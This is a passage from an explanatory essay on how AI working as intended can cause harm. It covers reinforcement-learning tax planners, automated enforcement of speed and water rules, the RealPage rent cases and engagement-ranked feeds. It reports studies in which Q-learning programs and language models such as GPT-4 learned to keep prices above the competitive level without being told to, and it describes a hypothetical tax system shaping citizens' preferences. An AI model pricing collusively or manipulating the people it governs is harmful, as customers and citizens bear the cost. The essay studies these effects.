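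In a 2021 preprint, Zheng, Trott and colleagues compared the planner with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxation. In a simple economy where each worker makes a single decision, the planner set almost the same rates as the formula. In the more complex world with four workers, it beat the formula by 8% on a measure that adds up everyone's wellbeing with more weight on the poor, and by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were only 2% and 8.6%.

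The formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder led it to buy less wood and stone, which reduced the incomes of gatherers in much lower tax brackets. The workers learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others, but the planner's taxes still did better than the formula's.

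In the main four-worker world, the preprint reports that the planner set the highest tax rates on middle incomes, with lower rates just above and just below them. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe the plan differently, with rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% on lower incomes. They doubt that voters would accept it. Zheng and colleagues wrote that nobody could give an intuitive explanation of the rates, and that the results were not ready for use as real policy.

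### What later simulations have achieved

Later researchers have simulated larger economies with more realistic people. *EconGym* (2025) is a testbed with households, firms, banks and governments, in which software can learn to set pensions and monetary policy as well as taxes. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) added rival governments that compete for capital. Such competition matters for the thought experiment because Mökander and Schroeder treat national borders as the limits within which the system learns, but wealthy people can move their money across borders to escape a tax. With two governments, Guo and colleagues' method reduced the Gini index for income by 5.0% and raised output by 4.1% compared with another learning algorithm. These figures do not show an improvement on any existing tax system.

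*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play the taxpayers. Its 100 simulated workers had personas based on US census data, such as an entrepreneur who feels that high taxes punish success. A language model also set the taxes, and its rates raised the researchers' welfare measure by 93% compared with actual US federal rates. According to the abstract, the model improved on Saez's approach, but in the detailed results a Saez-style schedule did better, raising welfare by 114% after the researchers tuned it by adjusting the rates step by step.

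In *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a language model set taxes for 50 simulated households over 120 months. Its taxes scored higher on equality times productivity than Saez's formula, US federal rates or no taxes. The untaxed economy was the least productive of the four, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' simulation it was always the most productive. The two studies measure productivity differently, one by average wealth and the other by income, but a government could hardly rely on such simulations while they give opposite results on whether taxes make an economy more or less productive.

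Language models may also be poor substitutes for taxpayers. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites evidence that the models' survey answers can match broad averages while varying too little from one simulated person to the next. That is a serious weakness in a study of inequality, which measures differences between people.

Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, relied more on real data, training simulated households on US spending surveys and calibrating the rest of the economy to official statistics. Their one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were within 0.8% of the true values, although the model did not predict the 2020 slump. The model also predicted that only 7% of people would work no hours, while about 24% of people in the test data reported working none. This error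 matters because people without work are among those whom redistribution affects most.

The researchers then had a language model propose policies, test them in the simulated economy and choose one. They compared its choices with those the same language model made without the simulation:

| Goal | Policy chosen | Progress towards the goal | Hours worked | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher GDP | Lower, less progressive income tax | +8.89% | +13.29% | +8.89% |
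| Higher social welfare | Higher, more progressive income tax | +34.40% | −12.39% | −11.11% |
| Larger pension fund | Pension contributions of 17.5% instead of 9.4% | +87.11% | −3.41% | −2.47% |

The software made more progress towards every goal when it could test policies first. It chose opposite tax policies for GDP and for welfare, and its success at one came at the expense of the other. All these gains occurred inside a simulation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the ranking of tax policies in the AI Economist depends on the chosen definition of welfare, and on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out, such as hiding income, which Zheng and colleagues' simulated workers could not do. Unlike the system in the thought experiment, none of these projects tries out taxes on a real population.

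### What is wrong with a system that works

Mökander and Schroeder find three tensions in their imagined tax system. One is that it pursues equality and leaves out other political values, such as freedom. Suppose a couple want to leave their shop to their daughter, and the system finds that heavily taxing inherited businesses would quickly lower the Gini index. The couple's wish doesn't enter the calculation unless it changes their behavior and so affects the index.

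The system also overrides citizens' sense of what they owe each other. Many people see taxes as their contribution to society, and some pay willingly for that reason. The system treats citizens as sources of revenue and learns from their past responses how to extract the most from each group. Mökander and Schroeder connect this with Immanuel Kant's view that people must not value each other only as instruments.

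Finally, the system undermines people's understanding of themselves as beings who decide their own ends. Weber held that science can provide means but cannot determine which ends to pursue. In Mökander and Schroeder's thought experiment, voters choose the goal and the software looks for ways to reach it. But the software also uses what it learns to shape taxpayers' attitudes and preferences, so it would influence what people want as well as how they get it. Mökander and Schroeder mention research showing that voters often support tax policies that go against their own interests, which could tempt a government to correct those voters' preferences.

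Even if the system had perfect data, made no errors, treated every ethnic group alike and achieved the lowest inequality possible, the couple would still lose the shop and taxpayers would still be experimental subjects. A more capable system would make the tensions worse, because it would predict people's responses more precisely and could influence them more effectively. Mökander and Schroeder acknowledge, however, that the system uses people as instruments in only one part of their lives, and that it is compatible with justice in the sense that citizens agreed democratically on its goal.

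### Adding the missing values

An engineer would probably reply that if freedom matters, the government should add it to the objective or make it a constraint. The system could then seek the lowest inequality possible without taking more than half of anyone's income, taxing small family businesses at death, or letting output fall. Mökander and Schroeder can hardly object, since their own design allows for several measures and explicit constraints. The reply answers much of their complaint about excluded values, because considering only equality is an avoidable design flaw.

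Someone still has to decide how much of one value is worth giving up for another, and that decision can be easy to miss when it is made through a technical detail. Zheng and colleagues multiplied equality by productivity, so doubling output is worth as much as doubling equality. Guo and colleagues multiplied equality (1 minus the Gini index) by the logarithm of output. If that logarithm is 10, doubling output is worth only as much as a 7% rise in equality. They used the logarithm to keep the numbers manageable, but it also makes their governments give growth far less weight relative to equality.

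Software could instead learn the balance from people's choices. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an experiment in which players received unequal numbers of coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The researchers trained an AI system to share out the fund in a way that would win the players' votes. It learned to reward players for the share of their own coins they gave, which helped poorer players, and to hold back money from those who gave little. New groups of players preferred its rule to several the researchers had devised.

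That is a compromise between values that nobody had to write down as a formula. But Tacchetti and colleagues point out that voting leaves out deliberation, and that the researchers counted votes by simple majority, which can ignore a minority's legitimate views. In one version of Karten and colleagues' simulation, three workers elected one of themselves to set taxes, and two kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off.

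Values about how the state treats people are harder to add. A rule against experimenting on citizens without their consent is easy to write, but a system that obeyed it could not do what Mökander and Schroeder describe. It would have to learn from simulations, which may not predict how people behave, or from volunteers, who may not behave like everyone else.

A sense of obligation to others is also hard to express as a number without changing its meaning. In one version of their simulation, Karten and colleagues had each worker judge whether the taxes were acceptable, and lowered the worker's score by a fixed amount if they were not. This discouraged the planner from setting taxes that workers resented, but it could offset the lower scores by giving those workers more money. A citizen who thinks a tax is unjust is making a claim about how the state should behave, and paying her to put up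 with the tax does not address that claim.

### Incentives and preferences

The worry about self-determination depends on whether the system changes what people want or only what they do. A petrol tax can get someone to take the bus without changing his opinion of cars. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, the workers' preferences stayed fixed and the planner changed only what each choice earned them, but the planner still improved on Saez's formula. Optimising taxes therefore does not require shaping preferences. Mökander and Schroeder added preference-shaping to their system, and a government could leave it out.

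Leaving persuasion out completely may be difficult, because tax systems affect attitudes anyway. Mökander and Schroeder cite research showing that people trust institutions more where rules are clear and consistently applied, as in Sweden. Americans dislike paying taxes partly because filing is hard and partly because they suspect others get a better deal. A system that aims for long-term results might discover that certain policies make people more willing to pay, and favour those policies even though nobody told it to persuade anyone. Removing attitude surveys from its data would make this less likely but not rule it out, since willingness to pay also affects tax receipts.

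The system's authority comes from the voters' choice of goal. If the system also influences whether they keep supporting that goal, their continued support is weaker evidence that they freely agree with the goal. But the same is true of any government programme that wins over the people it benefits, so the problem is not unique to AI.

### Would an ordinary finance ministry be any better?

Finance ministries already raise taxes on tobacco to change people's behaviour, and they already estimate how taxpayers will respond to new rates. Saez's formula, which describes a population by its incomes and its sensitivity to taxation, requires no AI. Mökander and Schroeder accept this, and say that optimisation intensifies a process that would probably continue without it. The same criticism therefore applies, in a milder form, to an ordinary ministry.

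The main difference is that a minister normally has to propose tax rates to a parliament, give reasons for them and risk defeat. In the thought experiment, the rates change automatically, and if the system resembled the AI Economist, nobody could explain them intuitively. Tacchetti and colleagues argue that social policies gain legitimacy by being transparent and interpretable. A couple who lose their shop to a minister's policy can ask what it was for and try to vote her out, but under the optimiser they could learn only that the policy lowered the index.

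A government could avoid much of this by letting the software propose taxes and leaving the decision to parliament, as it could with a model like Mi and colleagues'. Most of Mökander and Schroeder's objection is therefore to letting software make the decision, rather than to using it to calculate the effects. The safeguard would fail if legislators approved whatever the software proposed, like the appeal reviewers in Idaho who felt unqualified to question the Medicaid formula. Monthly rate changes would also give people much less time to plan or protest than an annual budget does. Mökander and Schroeder add that officials' discretion has so far softened the effect of bad laws.

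### Harms and wrongs

These tensions may not count as harms. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, criticise researchers for using "harm" to mean both harms and wrongs. Following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, they define a harm as a setback to someone's interests, which leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. A wrong is unjust treatment. A company that uses software to choose whom to lay off may harm a worker without wronging him if the choice is justified. A job applicant rejected by a biased program has been wronged, but she may not have been harmed if she already preferred another job and got it.

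On this view, the couple with the shop suffer a harm because they lose something they had a stake in. They are also wronged if the state was not entitled to take it, though a fair vote for redistribution may justify the taking. A poor family that gains money from the new taxes is better off. If the state wronged that family by experimenting on them, it did so without harming them, at least on balance.

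Shaped preferences are harder to classify, because someone the system has taught to like its taxes may not feel any loss. Diberardino and colleagues note that people can adapt to their circumstances and fail to notice a setback that others would easily recognise. Feinberg counted some freedom from coercion among people's interests, so a loss of self-determination could harm even a contented taxpayer.

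Strictly speaking, some of what Mökander and Schroeder describe is effectiveness harm, and some of it is wrongdoing that may harm nobody. A critic who alleges harm has to show that people are worse off, so evidence about their incomes can refute her. Rising incomes would not refute a critic who alleges a wrong, because she has to show that people had a claim to be treated differently. Diberardino and colleagues argue that developers should minimise harms, but should not build a system at all if they can reasonably expect it to wrong people.

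Mökander and Schroeder have not shown that their system would wrong anyone in this sense. They write of "tensions" and allow that some of the concerns may be misconceived. Kant's principle forbids treating people merely as means, so it allows using them as means while also respecting them as people with ends of their own. Taxpayers who voted for the experiment, understand it and can stop it are in a different position from those who did not know about it. The argument that the system wrongs people is strongest when it hides its experiments or shapes the opinions of the voters who are supposed to control it.

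### Bringing goals into the open

Mökander and Schroeder also see a benefit in optimisation, which requires someone to define the objective first. Without that requirement, a government can pass a tax law without saying exactly what it is for. Even citizens who don't understand how the system works can understand a goal such as greater equality and argue about whether it is the right one. Results like Mi and colleagues' could inform that argument. If the forecast was reliable, a voter who learned that a policy would raise a welfare measure by 34% and cut GDP by 11% would know far more about the choice than most budget speeches reveal.

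If the objective's meaning depended on details such as Guo and colleagues' logarithm, officials would have to publish it and also explain what the system would give up for a given gain. That could make agreement harder to reach. Mökander and Schroeder note that Marxists, liberals and conservatives all have reasons to support some redistribution, though very different ones. They might all vote for the same tax bill yet be unable to agree on a single formula for what it should achieve.

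## Rules applied without exception

In the tax thought experiment, software chooses the policy. Automation can also change the effect of a policy without changing its wording, because a rule's effect on people depends on how often someone applies it. Mökander and Schroeder suggest that people might not be comfortable with their current laws if governments carried out every one as predictably and efficiently as possible, without the chance and discretion that have so far "cushioned" the effect.

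Some of this cushioning comes from the street-level bureaucrats Lipsky described. Lipsky thought officials needed discretion because nobody can write instructions for every case they will meet (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025, *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*). Officials are also short of time. A traffic officer who can stop only one speeding car in a hundred will probably ignore a car doing 2 mph over the limit, whereas a camera can record every speeding car.

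### What certain detection does to a fine

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968. He treated offenders as people who compare what they gain from an offence with what it is likely to cost them. In its simplest form:

expected penalty = probability of being caught × fine

If the fine for speeding is $200 and the police catch 1% of offences, each offence costs the driver $2 on average. Cameras that catch every offence would raise that to $200, a hundredfold increase that no legislator has voted for. A commuter who speeds once on each of 250 working days would pay $50,000 a year instead of about $500. To keep the expected penalty the same, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $2.

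Fines are high partly because few offences are detected. Police officers cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a government can deter speeding cheaply by catching few drivers and fining them heavily. *Speed Limit* (2023) likewise observes that authorities usually turn to heavy penalties when they cannot supervise drivers well enough. The high fine makes up for the offences that go unpunished. If every offence leads to a fine, that reason for a high fine no longer applies, but the statute still sets the same amount.

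In practice the commuter would slow down long before she paid $50,000. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) cites New York City figures that speeding had fallen by an average of 73% at fixed cameras in 750 school zones by December 2021. *Data Enforced* (2021) found that at 29 camera sites in Washington, DC, the share of passing traffic receiving citations fell from 1.18% in the first month to 0.79% after a year. These figures cover only the camera sites, and some drivers may speed up again after passing them. Still, anyone who objects to perfect enforcement of speed limits has to consider the crashes it could prevent.

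When detection is certain, a fine may deter more than the legislature intended. A driver who is sure to pay $200 will speed only if speeding is worth more than $200 to her, even on an empty motorway at dawn, where the risk to anyone else may be tiny.

The chance of being caught can also rise too gradually to prompt a vote. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (2026), a study of speeding enforcement, counted about 20 active fixed cameras in 2014 and more than 100 by mid-2024. Each new camera slightly raises the expected penalty for speeding, even if the fine stays the same. Fixed cameras are expensive to buy and maintain, so *Smartphone-Based Method* proposes using phones to measure speeds and identify vehicles, which would make near-constant detection much cheaper.

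Legislators may never have wanted full enforcement. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, gives the example of Interstate 270 in Maryland, where the limit is 55 mph and a driver who kept to it would risk being hit from behind. He suggests that strict laws with limited enforcement might be "optimal hypocrisy", since the strict wording satisfies activists. If so, enforcing the limit automatically would impose a rule that few people expected to live under. But when nearly everyone breaks the law, limited enforcement also lets the police stop almost anyone they like.

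### Fresno's water meters

Van Doren was reviewing *Man vs. Machine* (2023), a working paper by the economists Oliver Browne, Ludovica Gazze, Michael Greenstone and Olga Rostapshova. They tested automated enforcement on households in Fresno, California, where smart meters could detect violations of the city's water-conservation rules. The economists randomly assigned households to automated enforcement or in-person inspections, and to different fine levels.

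Automating a city's enforcement of its water-use rules raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14%. Violations fell by 17% and water use by 3%, while higher fines had little effect. Complaints rose by 1,102%, and the city cancelled the automated enforcement.

In Becker's formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the probability of being caught, but Fresno's households responded much more to the probability. That is a reason to prefer small, certain fines to large, rare ones. *Speed Limit* also recommends more enforcement instead of higher penalties.

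Some of the complaints may have been about mistakes, since a meter measures how much water a household uses but not what the water is used for. But Fresno had gone from punishing one household in a thousand to one in seven under the same rules, which could explain much of the anger even if every fine was correct. More accurate meters would not have helped people who objected to being caught. Their losses are effectiveness harm, though neighbours who had obeyed the rules may have thought the fines were overdue.

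### One speed limit, 52 programs

The deterrence arithmetic depends on everyone knowing what counts as one offence. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti found that programmers disagree about this. They took speed data from a commuter's hour-long drive in a Toyota Prius, added a realistic set of speed limits, and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would find the violations and issue mock tickets.

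According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the participants were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks to finish the task. The researchers asked one group to enforce "the letter of the law" and another to enforce its intent. They gave a third group a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and also explained it aloud.

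Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) later wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets in an hour's drive. At $200 a ticket, the drive would cost more than $100,000. The same route had at most two police cars on any given day, and often none.

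The programs differed so much because a speed limit leaves several choices open. A sensor that takes readings continuously can turn one stretch of speeding into hundreds of readings. The programmer has to decide whether each reading or each unbroken run of readings counts as an offence, and whether a longer run deserves a larger fine. If the program issues a ticket for every reading, doubling the sensor's sampling rate doubles the driver's fines. An officer with a speed gun doesn't face these choices, because she takes a reading and stops the car.

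Programmers also have to decide how much speeding to tolerate. Ars Technica notes that most police officers allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit. Some tolerance seems hard to avoid, since hills pushed the test car over the limit even with cruise control set exactly to it. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own software, all said no except one, who would agree if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

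The program that issued 500 tickets in the experiment may have failed, or it may have worked too well. Practical Ethics distinguishes an algorithm that gets a fact wrong from one that gets the facts right in a situation where some discretion would be better. The 500-ticket program gets the speeds right, but if a court would treat the drive as a handful of offences, the program has misapplied the law and the extra tickets are harm from failure. Only the tickets that a court would uphold can count as harm from perfect enforcement.

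Software meant to apply the law can easily misapply it. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into software that would tell ordinary people how the law applied to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even with a law student on the team, most of the tools gave incorrect advice and made the law stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors. The participants were students, but Escher and colleagues argue that many real legal tools are also built on short timelines by developers without training in both law and computer science. An agency may therefore be wrong when it says its software merely applies the rule.

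Better programmers, human or machine, could avoid many of those errors. But even the most skilled programmer cannot tell from a speed limit how many offences an hour of speeding contains, so someone with the authority to make rules has to decide.

### The case for removing discretion

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) support automated enforcement for the same reasons they support the rule of law. They begin with the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree when they are at the mercy of someone else's arbitrary will, even if that person treats them well. A slave whose kind owner never interferes with her is still not free, because he could. Pettit calls this domination. By his test, people are free of it if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

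Laws reduce domination by restricting what officials can do, but officials still have to interpret the laws. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a rule that lets police search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens approved the rule in a fair vote, whether someone gets searched still depends on the officer's judgement, because the phrase is vague and the authorities often defer to the officer. Pettit would accept this power if people could contest its use, had good reason to trust the police, and had equal influence over the law behind it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that the person searched is still subject to another's will, and that such trust is hard to secure. An automated system has no will of its own, and nobody can win its favour by being deferential.

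One objection is that an automated system just carries out the will of the people who designed it. Sparks and Jayaram answer that a general decision made in advance is still better than a new decision in each case, because people can learn the rule and plan around it. They also require that the people's representatives or their delegates introduce the system, that citizens be able to contest its decisions, and that it use only factors everyone can accept. A bank's private lending algorithm could fail all three conditions.

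The argument for enforcing rules without exception is strongest where officials use discretion against people with little power. Hartzog and colleagues defend discretion, but they quote the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who writes that police often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for other crimes, and that repeatedly singling out drivers by race alienates whole communities. When nearly everyone breaks a speed limit, as on Interstate 270, police have a pretext to stop almost any driver. A camera that fines every driver over the limit removes that pretext, though someone still chooses which roads get cameras.

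The argument is weaker as a justification for the size of the penalty. Sparks and Jayaram treat automation as a more complete version of the rule of law, but if automation makes a penalty a hundred times heavier without a vote, citizens have not controlled that penalty. By Sparks and Jayaram's own standards, lawmakers should reconsider the fine, the tolerance and the definition of an offence before they automate enforcement. Mökander and Schroeder agree with them that automation makes people less dependent on arbitrariness and chance, and their remark about cushioning is a reply to this argument.

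A man whom a judge sends to prison can blame the judge, who may feel his resentment. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that this gives him some influence over how the law treats him and makes the relationship less unequal. He can criticise an automated system, but it makes no sense to resent it, and its designers may truthfully say that they did not foresee his case. Sparks and Jayaram are not sure whether a democratic community needs this kind of blame or can manage with criticism alone.

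### The case for keeping some inefficiency

Hartzog and colleagues divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that an agency that automates one stage should generally preserve inefficiency in the others. If the agency uses cameras for surveillance, a human should review what they flag, and if it uses software to issue penalties, a human should hear the appeals. The law already creates this kind of inefficiency by requiring police to get authorisation for wiretaps they could easily install without it. Hartzog and colleagues would also let people use some countermeasures against surveillance, such as masks.

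Enforcing every law without exception could be harmful. Legislators probably expected enforcement to be costly when they wrote most existing laws, and so expected the police to concentrate on serious cases. Human officials can also respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw, such as a driver rushing someone to hospital. And perfect enforcement could prevent the social change that sometimes comes from people breaking unjust laws, as Martin Luther King and Gandhi did.

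*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) similarly argues that searches such as DNA matching endanger society because they detect crime "too well". It makes this argument even though developers can design such searches to tell police nothing about a person until it is very likely that he committed the crime, which answers much of the usual worry about innocent people's privacy.

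Hartzog and colleagues build partly on the law professor Paul Ohm's proposal to make information "hard but possible" to obtain. Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle later used the term "desirable inefficiency" for systems that designers deliberately make slower or more costly to protect some other value. For example, the stock exchange IEX routes orders through miles of coiled cable so that the fastest traders lose their advantage. Iowa City similarly drafted an ordinance that bars the use of automatic devices to enforce certain traffic laws unless an officer or parking attendant is there, sees the offence and personally issues the ticket.

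Inefficiency is a good answer to unforeseen circumstances if the official who slows things down looks at the facts, but it is a poor answer to excessive penalties. An officer who is short of time misses many offenders by chance, whether or not they have good excuses. A legislature could instead cut the fine or write a 10 mph tolerance into the law, which would treat every driver alike. Hartzog and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping police discretion can preserve police bias.

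Human review may not add much mercy either. Hartzog and colleagues describe Steve Silva, a police officer in Modesto, California, who checked about 40 possible red-light violations each morning. He rejected around 20% of them because the photograph was poor, a large vehicle blocked the view, he could not identify the driver, or the case was too close to call. These are doubts about the evidence, so Silva was mostly correcting the system's failures. A better camera would have made much of his work unnecessary, but it would not have helped drivers who clearly ran the light for a good reason.

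The political theorist Bernardo Zacka defends discretion on different grounds. According to Schmitz and Bryson, he argues that a bureaucracy benefits from officials with different moral outlooks because they correct and complement one another. One may notice hardship that another overlooks, and some will question a bad instruction or make it public. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares AI systems to the officials Zacka calls "indifferent", and warns that widespread use of systems with the same disposition would threaten this variety.

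Schmitz and Bryson point out that this argument survives advances in technology better than Lipsky's. If officials need discretion because no rulebook covers every case, software that can process more information may reduce that need. But software cannot replace disagreement among officials in the same way, and may eliminate that disagreement. They fear that bureaucracies would then be less able to resist extreme policies, including those a government has adopted legitimately.

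Variety among officials benefits the institution, but it can be unfair to individuals. A claimant whose file goes to the strictest official in the office is not helped by a lenient colleague at the next desk. Sparks and Jayaram want to end her dependence on who happens to judge her. However, if a government ordered the whole office to do something cruel, she might need at least one official who would refuse. Whether she is better off with the machine therefore depends partly on how much she can trust the people who write its rules.

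## Systems that serve their owner well at other people's expense

A company buys software to serve its own goal, usually profit, whereas a government that automates speed limit enforcement at least claims to act for the people it fines. The company's software may harm other people even if it works as intended. Software that sets prices, ranks posts, plans shifts or screens applicants can do this, although better performance does not always make the harm worse.

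### Prices that rise without an agreement

Competition keeps prices down because each seller can win customers by charging less than its rivals. Sellers who agree not to do this form a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. But sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement, if each expects that a price cut would start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. Competition authorities have mostly tolerated it, partly because they think it is extremely hard for people to achieve.

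Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple pricing programs would learn to collude by themselves. They simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every period, both firms simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, and each customer bought one of the products or neither.

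Each firm used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every price it can charge. In this market a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 225 rows and 15 columns. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates the cell it has just used:

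new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor δ, 0.95 in the main experiments, determines how much next period's profit counts relative to this period's. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually moved towards those with the highest estimates. They had no advance information about the market, no way to communicate, and no instructions to keep prices up.

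Calvano and colleagues measured the result with an index they call the profit gain:

profit gain = (profit earned − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what a firm earns when neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. Monopoly profit is what each would earn if a single owner set both prices. The index is 0% when firms compete fully and earn the competitive profit, and 100% when they collude perfectly and earn the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the two programs scored between 70% and 90%. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the index was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left the market at random.

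High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting a rival was profitable, in which case better programs would bring prices down. To rule this out, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, typically by 13% from a starting price of 1.78, and in most cases both programs returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers set δ to 0.35, so that future losses from a price war mattered little, the index dropped to 16%, most of which could be due to the limited set of prices available.

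Programs that set optimal prices against each other earned, if anything, slightly more than those that did not. Prices were therefore high because the programs were good at making money, and customers' losses are a harm from AI that works too well.

How much this matters outside a simulation depends partly on speed. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which would take about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes, although they began to raise prices much earlier. Training against one rival also transferred poorly to another. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time.

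### Language models as price-setters

Language models remove the need for that long training, since a shopkeeper can ask one for a price on the first day. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had models set prices for the two firms in essentially the same market for 300 periods. Each model could see up to 100 past periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with its own notes from the previous period. Its instructions, in plain language, were to maximise the user's long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or price wars or reveal that the competitor was also a machine.

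The main experiment used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had the market to itself. In 21 runs, the researchers repeated in the instructions that profit came first. In another 21, they pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. Profits came close to the monopoly level under the profit-first instructions. Under the undercutting instructions, they averaged 28.62 per firm, which on Calvano and colleagues' index is 55% of the way from competitive profit (22.29) to monopoly profit (33.75).

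To find out why prices were high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier moments in the simulations and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set prices higher by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount. So text expressing fear of a price war was one cause of the high prices. It was probably not the only cause, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars.

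In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-first instructions. Average profit was 27.19, an index of 43%. Customers paid an average price of 1.79, about a fifth more than the competitive price of 1.47. The monopoly price was 1.92. GPT-5.2 collected less of the possible monopoly profit than GPT-4 had with the same instructions, so in this case a more capable model did less harm.

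Nobody in these markets has to intend the result. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it would not. A merchant could believe that answer and still charge more than the competitive price. However, merchants have a reason to choose more competitive instructions. When one firm used the profit-first instructions and the other used the undercutting instructions, the undercutting firm earned more, though both still charged more than the competitive price.

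Sellers can argue that pricing software saves labour and responds quickly to changes in demand, which could lower their costs. The simulations cannot test this because they hold the cost of production at 1. But to bring GPT-5.2's average price back down to the competitive level, sellers would have to save about a third of that cost and pass all of it on to customers, which is a lot to expect from software that only sets prices. Fish and colleagues cite research on real markets showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but such firms may differ from others in ways that also affect markups.

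### The RealPage cases

The best-known legal dispute over pricing software concerns people who may have colluded through it, rather than programs that learned to collude on their own. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants filed class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest US apartment owners and operators. They alleged that the software enabled landlords to collude to raise rents, and that competing landlords supplied it with private data about their leases.

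A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's rent-pricing software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling companies also agreed to change their business practices but deny wrongdoing, and the parties settled before the court decided the case.

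Public authorities have brought their own cases. Blackstone's subsidiary LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). The property manager Willow Bridge has settled in the same North Carolina court (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*). The District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

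If the tenants' allegations are correct, the software harmed them by doing what landlords bought it to do, and a better version would have raised rents further. A landlord could reply that software that closely tracks demand also recommends lower rents for flats that would otherwise stand empty. The settlements do not show which effect was larger, because companies often settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Finding out would require comparing rents in similar buildings with and without the software, and even that could miss part of the effect if other landlords raised their rents to match.

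Calvano and colleagues' programs would be harder to challenge in court because they left no trace of joint action. Tenants could at least point to a shared supplier and shared data.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies mostly sell advertising, so they earn more when people spend longer on their platforms. They typically rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that a user will reply to a post, share it or linger over it. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten such actions, including spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

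Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking algorithm with a chronological feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Because the chronological tweets also reflected whom each user chose to follow, the comparison shows what the algorithm added to that choice.

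The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers vary. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Engagement feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

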